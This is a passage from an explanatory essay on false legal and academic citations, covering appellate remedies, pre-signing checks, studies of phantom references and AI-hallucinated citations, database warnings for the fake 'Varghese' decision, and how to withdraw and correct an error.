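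Suppose 100 orders cite false authorities, and ten of them would come out differently under real law. Vacating all 100 would correct those ten but also repeat 90 proceedings that would end the same way. If appeals courts instead vacate only the orders where they think the error mattered, they might vacate eight of the ten wrong orders and 20 of the others. That would avoid 72 repeat proceedings but leave two people with the wrong result, which may be tolerable in disputes over small sums but not in murder cases.

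The best rule is probably to set the order aside unless the party defending it shows, using real authorities and undisputed facts, that the result had to be the same. Under this rule, the order in the deadline example would stand, but the one in *Shahid* would be set aside because the key facts were in dispute. In a case like *Henry County*, the appeals court could decide the legal question itself. A court could still apply the forfeiture rule to a party whose own lawyer drafted the order, but it should be more reluctant to do so when someone's liberty is at stake.

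The same presumption suits government agencies even better. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision, American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave and do not supply better ones. If an agency's central reason depends on an invented authority, a court should usually send the decision back to the agency, though a false citation on a side issue may be harmless.

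When vacating an order would remove someone's protection, an appeals court could leave the order in force for a few weeks while a judge reconsiders it. This makes most sense if the order is probably right and lifting it would do harm that is hard to undo.

### Checks before signing

The easiest safeguard for a court is to make the drafting lawyer certify the citations. In July 2026, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued such a requirement for both briefs and proposed orders (Emadi, 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*). Ellerbe (2026), a judge in the same court, warned that she would not accept mistake, lack of technical expertise or lack of time as an excuse for failing to comply with her own certification order. However, a lawyer can sign a certificate without opening any of the cited cases.

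The times in this table are rough estimates for an order with eight citations.

| Check | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Get a certificate from the drafting lawyer | Almost nothing for the court | The lawyer signs without checking |
| Look up each number and compare the case name | 8 minutes | A real case does not support the text |
| Read the cited passages | 80 minutes | The order leaves out a binding authority |
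| Require a copy of every authority | Up to an hour of a lawyer's or clerk's time | Nobody reads the copies |
| Have a second clerk review the draft | One to two hours | The second clerk trusts the first |
| Give the other side time to object | Several days' delay | The other side does not check either |
| Write the order in chambers | Several hours | The judge's staff introduce their own errors |

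A judge who signs ten such orders a week could look up every case in 80 minutes, but reading all the cited passages would take more than 13 hours. A reasonable compromise is to look up every case and read only the authorities that the result depends on. If each order has two of those, the reading adds three hours and twenty minutes. Judges should do more when the stakes are high or one side has no lawyer.

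Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and final drafts come with printed copies of the cited cases. These checks would probably have exposed the invented Fourth Circuit decision if someone had carried them out. But both judges said the wrong document had reached the docket, and neither letter describes a new control on who may docket a document. Courts could require the judge to approve the exact file before anyone dockets it, which would take a few minutes.

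An agency can use the same checks, but it usually can't count on an opposing party to object. A second official should therefore look up the legal sources that support the decision, and the decision letter should list them with links. The person affected, or an adviser at a free legal clinic, can then check them before the deadline to appeal.

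## How false citations are copied and how they are withdrawn

An official who checks the sources in a decision letter protects its recipient, but the same false citation may already be in other documents. Writers copy references from each other, and a reference looks more trustworthy when it appears in several places. Most research on this copying concerns scientific papers, which are public and easy to search in bulk.

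### Copying before language models

A journal article that does not exist had collected nearly 400 citations by 2017, before ChatGPT was released, according to Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) in *The mystery of the phantom reference*. It began as an example of the reference format that the publisher Elsevier wanted authors to use. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames sloppy writing, sloppy quality control and possibly a fault in referencing or proofing software.

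The same kind of error appeared more recently in a Canadian education plan. DigiconAsia reports that some of its references came from style guides that label their examples as fictitious. Educators who reviewed the plan suspected that a language model had supplied the references. That is plausible, but the Elsevier example shows that people can also copy a made-up reference from a guide.

Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how common copying is in *Read before you cite!* (2003). Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, gives their result as 70% to 90% of citations copied from other reference lists by people who had not read the original. The reasoning starts from how misprints arise. Someone who takes a reference from the original paper and mistypes a page number will usually make a new mistake. Someone who copies the reference from another list will repeat a mistake that is already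 there. The number of different misprints, divided by the total number of misprints, therefore approximates the share of writers who went to the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 references to a famous paper contain a misprint, but there are only 40 different misprints among them:

share who went to the original ≈ 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

The other 80% would be copies. This calculation assumes that copiers rarely add misprints of their own, that two people rarely make the same misprint by chance, and that people whose citations contain misprints are typical of everyone who cites the paper. Its most doubtful assumption is that people who copy a reference have not read the paper. A researcher may read an article and still paste the reference from a colleague's list. If half of the copiers in the example did that, only 40% of the citations would come from people who had not read the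 paper. Repeated misprints are therefore better evidence of copying than of not reading.

Samsonau also cites a 2017 review in which Mogull combined 15 studies and estimated a quotation error rate of 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%). In most of these errors, the cited source did not support the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated to it, so they resemble the misgrounded citations in legal documents. Although the two estimates come from different papers, together they suggest that most copied references are sound. Copying a reference without reading the source usually does no visible harm, which may be why people keep doing it.

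### One wrong title in sixteen papers

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, searched for invalid citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and computer security conferences from 2020 to 2025. Their software extracted 2.2 million citations, looked for each title in academic databases and on the web, and flagged 2,530 that had no close match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flagged citations and found that 1,301 were valid and 490 referred to websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid: 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details.

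About 1.07% of the papers contained at least one invalid citation. The yearly figure stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the figures for 2020 to 2022 mostly reflect human error. Some of the untraceable citations may also refer to real papers that few people can access. The rise in 2025 is consistent with heavier use of AI, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone does not prove the cause.

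The study may have missed many errors. The researchers checked 400 of the citations the software passed and found none invalid. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or some 16,000 missed citations among the 2.2 million. The software compared only titles, so it would also pass a real title with invented authors.

The most widely repeated error was in 16 papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to it. It garbles the title of a real paper, "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", as "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". Samsonau, whose own paper presents software for checking citations, mistakenly describes it as "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers". Anyone who copies that description without opening the original study will repeat the mistake.

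The sixteen groups of researchers may all have clicked the same "cite" button rather than copied from each other. Xu and colleagues found that the button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, returns the wrong title. In a survey of 94 researchers for the same study, 41.5% admitted pasting ready-made references without checking them. Most respondents got their references from Google Scholar's "cite" button, while only 4.8% copied them from other papers. A faulty record in a popular tool can therefore spread an error further than any single paper. Xu and colleagues also traced one clear case in which later papers copied a wrong citation from an earlier conference paper.

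### Copying or the same invention twice

Language models add another way for the same false reference to appear in unrelated documents. Different people can ask similar models about the same topic and receive the same invented citation.

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a submission that cited an article he had never written. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) gives the article's title as "Education governance and datafication" and its supposed source as a 2021 issue of the *European Educational Research Journal*. When he searched for the title, he found another version, dated 2022, with a different journal and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson has published in the first journal and has written with Piattoeva, and the title fits his research. A paper about this false citation, summarised in Digital Humanities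 Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, a model could produce the same combination for many users.

Copying probably also contributed. Tay (2025), a librarian, reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry labelled "[CITATION]", which then gathers citations as a real paper would. Researchers who find the entry may assume that the paper exists. Two other academic indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, do not seem to create such entries. Some of the papers citing the nonexistent paper are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay thinks human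 error may explain these citations, but warns that the papers containing them are of poor quality and may be misdated.

Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited the fake article. A paid version sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors. A model that searches the web can copy an existing false reference as well as invent a new one.

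It can be hard to tell how a false citation was copied. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 false citations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One, to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of a paper by Beltran and colleagues, who later corrected the citation. Ansari infers that a language model learned the false citation from that first version and reproduced it. Tay doubts that models pick up individual errors this way, because each one makes up a tiny part of the training text. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied the reference themselves, or used a model that found it online.

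Several kinds of evidence would help separate copying from repeated invention.

| Evidence | Suggests copying | Suggests repeated invention |
|---|---|---|
| Small accidental details | The same misprint or missing author in each document | The same title with different years, journals or pages |
| Neighbouring references | The same references in the same order | Different references around it |
| Links between the documents | The later document cites the earlier one | The writers had no apparent contact with each other's work |
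| New tests with web search turned off | Models almost never produce the reference | Models often produce it |
| Drafting records | A writer pasted it from another document | It first appears in a model's answer |

An exact match between two false citations is some evidence of copying, because models tend to invent different citations each time. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, real citations recurred much more often than invented ones. On their measure of stability, the best average scores were 0.58 for real citations and 0.23 for invented ones.

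Even if a model rarely produces a particular false citation, several people can receive it independently when the model has many users. If 1,000 people ask about a topic and 1% of the answers contain the citation, about ten people will receive it without any copying. A researcher who asks the model 300 times and never sees the citation can conclude only that its rate is probably below 1%. Failing to reproduce a false citation therefore does not show that people copied it. Drafting records would be the best evidence of where the citation came from, but outsiders rarely have them.

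### How checking software can overstate the problem

The accuracy of a count of false citations depends on the method used to find them. In January 2026, İlter reported in the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and interpreted this as evidence of widespread hallucination. İlter then audited the same papers again and withdrew that conclusion. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

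The first audit used PDF files. Its software misread some identifiers by including the text after them, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter read the references from the source files, searched several databases, and checked unresolved and partly matched references by hand. A failed search no longer counted as proof that a work did not exist.

None of the 939 citations that the first audit had labelled as phantoms was fabricated, and the audit missed all 13 references that were. Nine of those 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, so a better search tool would not have removed the need to check by hand.

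Errors in a database can also make correct references look wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes many conference papers. In 229 of them, the published PDF was correct and the ACM's data was wrong. Software that relied on that data would have treated these mismatches as the authors' mistakes.

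As in checks of legal briefs, false alarms outnumber real errors when the errors are rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a test with 467 fake and 2,889 genuine references. GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of the fakes but also flagged 1,380 genuine references. CiteAudit, a specialised checker, caught all the fakes and flagged only 100 genuine references (about 3.5%). At that rate, it would flag roughly 310 genuine references in İlter's collection along with the 13 fabricated ones, so about 24 of every 25 warnings would be wrong.

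In a larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. To limit false alarms, they measured how many references had no match before language models became common, then counted only the increase above that level as hallucinations. This removes errors that were equally common before and after. They estimate that about 147,000 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 in the four collections they studied.

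Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate of papers with fabricated references was one in 2,828 in 2023. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit's checking system had a precision of 91%.

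| Audit | Papers | Result | Treatment of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models | 0.14% of references fabricated | Hand checks of unresolved references |
| Xu and colleagues | Conference papers on AI and security, 2025 | 1.61% of papers with an invalid citation | Hand checks of every flagged citation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Papers on arXiv, a preprint site, August 2025 | 0.39% of references hallucinated | Subtracts the earlier error rate |
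| Topaz and colleagues, as reported by Retraction Watch | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% of papers with a fabricated reference | Automatic filters |

Two of these audits count references and two count papers, so nobody should rank the fields by these percentages.

Audits can also miss the false citations that people copy most. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed that several papers had cited the same title, so Williamson's phantom would probably have passed. This rule keeps real works that are hard to find from being counted as false, but it makes the audit a poor measure of how far phantoms spread.

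Software can narrow the search cheaply. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) puts the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper. People then have to check what the software flags, which is more work and took Xu and colleagues a month.

### The later history of "Varghese"

Legal citations are easier to check than academic ones in one respect, because a volume and page number identify a single place to look, while an academic reference may be to any of thousands of journals or websites. However, the fake "Varghese" decision from *Mata v. Avianca* shows that a false authority can get into the databases lawyers use for checking.

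The copy of the fake decision "Varghese" that Judge Castel attached to his ruling in June 2023 carried the watermark "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis still included its full text as part of the ruling. They also added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases.

Within a few days, both publishers removed the text and added disclaimers. They put an image of the fake decision in its place, so readers could see what Castel had attached without being able to follow its citations.

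By June 2026, the only other court that had cited "Varghese" was the Fifth Circuit, which used it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* to illustrate the danger of invented cases. Courts had cited *Mata*, the ruling that exposed "Varghese" as fake, 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw.

That is encouraging, but "Varghese" may be the fake case that lawyers are least likely to cite by mistake, because it is famous as a fake and a search for its name now turns up warnings. An invented case in an unnoticed brief has neither the fame nor the warnings. The count also covers only citations by courts, so it does not show how often briefs, articles or advice letters have relied on "Varghese".

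### What the database warnings tell a reader

Westlaw added a notice to decisions involving suspected hallucinations, usually within a day or two of receiving them. In June 2026, Westlaw stated in this notice that the document discussed unverified citations, probably generated by AI tools that a party or lawyer had used, and that these were "not attributable to the Court". It also stated that the citations remained in the text as part of the official record but had no links.

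Lexis was introducing a box at the top of the page to warn readers that the decision contains references that nobody could verify and that may be invalid. The box has a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. Lexis also planned to let readers jump to the first suspected citation and see what was wrong with it.

Removing the links matters because many false citations use the number of a real case. Lexis and Westlaw had both occasionally linked a fake case name to the real decision at that number. A reader who clicked would have reached that decision and might have taken the working link as confirmation. Lexis designed its new system to prevent this, and UNC Law Library expected Westlaw to do something similar.

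Most decisions with these notices punish someone for citing fake cases, and their own reasoning may be sound. A lawyer needs to check whether the court relied on the false citations or exposed them. Westlaw's wording could mislead here because it attributes the citations to a party or lawyer. It would not fit an opinion like the one Judge Neals withdrew, in which an intern in his chambers had introduced the errors.

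If a judge signs an order that cites an invented case and nobody complains, the editors have little reason to add a notice. A reader who downloads the decision from a court's website will not see a notice that exists only on Westlaw or Lexis.

### False authorities in legal commentary

Lawyers also learn about cases from client bulletins, law reviews, news articles and websites. An error in one of these can reach many people who never see the brief or order it came from. Invented cases reached court this way in the California dispute over a dog, where the source was a Reddit article, and in *Gharavi v. Google*, where the source was Bloomberg Law.

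Two examples can't show how often legal commentary contains false authorities. Both came to light because someone in a lawsuit had a reason to check. Charlotin's database can't show the frequency either, because a client who follows a faulty bulletin may never go to court.

Legal scholarship offers some indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 1.91% of references on SSRN were hallucinated in August 2025, the highest rate among the four collections they studied. SSRN hosts working papers in the social sciences and humanities as well as law, and the researchers give no separate figure for law. They searched for academic titles, so they would also have missed most false citations to court decisions. The estimate still suggests that law professors and their readers should be careful.

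AI search may make such errors harder to recognise. Tay's experience with ChatGPT concerned an academic article, but the same thing could happen with a case. If a law firm's website cites an invented decision, an AI search tool that retrieves the page may present the decision as real and cite the firm as the source. Even an article that lists fake cases as a warning could have this effect if the tool's answer includes a case name but omits the warning. Lawyers should therefore use commentary, and any AI answer based on it, only to find cases, not to confirm that they exist.

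### Withdrawing an error that others have used

A person who finds an error in their own document should first stop further use of the document. They should mark it as withdrawn and keep a copy, since they will need the exact wording to find out who repeated the error. They should then trace the copies, warn the people who relied on them, publish a correction, and check whether the conclusions still stand.

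Suppose a law firm sends its clients a bulletin in March saying that manufacturers have 60 days to report a certain safety fault, and cites an invented case. In May, a lawyer discovers that the case does not exist and that the regulation allows only 30 days.

#### Tracing the copies

The firm should search for the name of the invented case, its number and any invented quotation. It should also search for the 60-day rule on its own, because someone may have kept the rule and dropped the citation. Such a copy is the hardest to find and may do the most harm, because nothing in it looks false.

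The search should cover the firm's advice letters, templates and briefs as well as the public web. If the firm uses a retrieval tool, it should also remove the bulletin from the tool's document collection. Otherwise, the tool may keep repeating the wrong deadline with a link to the firm's own bulletin. The firm should also ask the people who received the bulletin whether they passed it on.

#### Notifying the people who relied on it

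The firm should first call the clients most likely to act on the error, because a general announcement is too slow for someone about to miss a deadline. It should then write to everyone else who received the bulletin. In each case, it should identify the false statement, give the correct rule if it has confirmed it, and explain what the client needs to check. A manufacturer that read only "We have updated our March bulletin" would not learn that it may already be late. If a lawyer used the same false authority in a court filing, the duty of candour requires a correction to the court.

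Organisations should make it easy for employees to report false citations. An employee who expects to be punished for any false citation has a reason to fix it without telling anyone. Retraction Watch quotes PLOS, a scientific publisher, as saying that it does not automatically treat fabricated references as research misconduct, because misconduct involves intent. A firm can take the same approach and correct the document before deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

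#### Publishing a dated correction

The firm should publish the correction at the same web address as the original and date it. İlter's second version is a good model. It gives the original 17.0% figure, explains that faulty software produced most of it, lists the errors and states the new result. A reader who had quoted the old figure can see that it is wrong and why. Australia's employment department was much less helpful when it replaced Deloitte's report with a version containing "identified corrections" that it did not list.

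Correcting a false citation without announcing it can leave the error in circulation. Beltran and colleagues removed the "Neuralrgb-d" reference from later versions of their paper, but it still appeared in a paper at NeurIPS 2025. It is unclear whether a public warning would have prevented this. Later reviewers do not reliably catch false references either. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

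The firm also has to decide how to show the false citation in the correction. Software may copy a citation printed as ordinary text, as happened with "Varghese", but people who search for the invented case may never find a warning that shows it only as an image. The best compromise is probably to print the name once, with the words "this case does not exist" in the same sentence, and to leave out any link or invented quotation. ChatGPT sometimes identified Williamson's phantom citation as false because the supposed authors had posted about it publicly, so a searchable warning can help software as well as people.

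#### Rechecking the conclusions

When a citation is found to be false, someone should research the legal question again, preferably without looking at the old answer, and then keep, narrow or remove the statement it supported. Replacing only the citation is not enough, because someone looking for a source to fit the old sentence is likely to accept a poor match. Critics made this complaint about Deloitte's replacement references.

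The firm then has to follow each change into the documents that used the conclusion. A record like this example, whose entries are invented, helps it keep track.

| Copy | Person notified | What it affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March bulletin | Everyone on the mailing list, May 6 | General advice on the deadline | Correction published at the same address |
| A client's safety procedure | Compliance officer, by phone, May 5 | The deadline that employees follow | Changed to 30 days; two earlier faults under review |
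| The firm's template for advice letters | Partner in charge, May 5 | Three letters sent since March | Template removed and all three clients called |
| Another firm's web article, without the case citation | The article's author, May 6 | The same 60-day rule | No reply; second message sent on May 20 |

The most urgent entry is the two earlier faults in the client's row. The client may have reported them late because it trusted the bulletin, and correcting the procedure does not undo any delay. The client may still have to file a report, explain the delay to the regulator, or warn customers.

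The firm should repeat its search after a few weeks, because someone may have saved the old bulletin and used it after the correction. It can close an entry when the person responsible confirms that they have changed the document and dealt with any decisions based on it. The other firm may leave its article online, so the correction has to be clear enough that a reader who finds both pages knows which one to believe.
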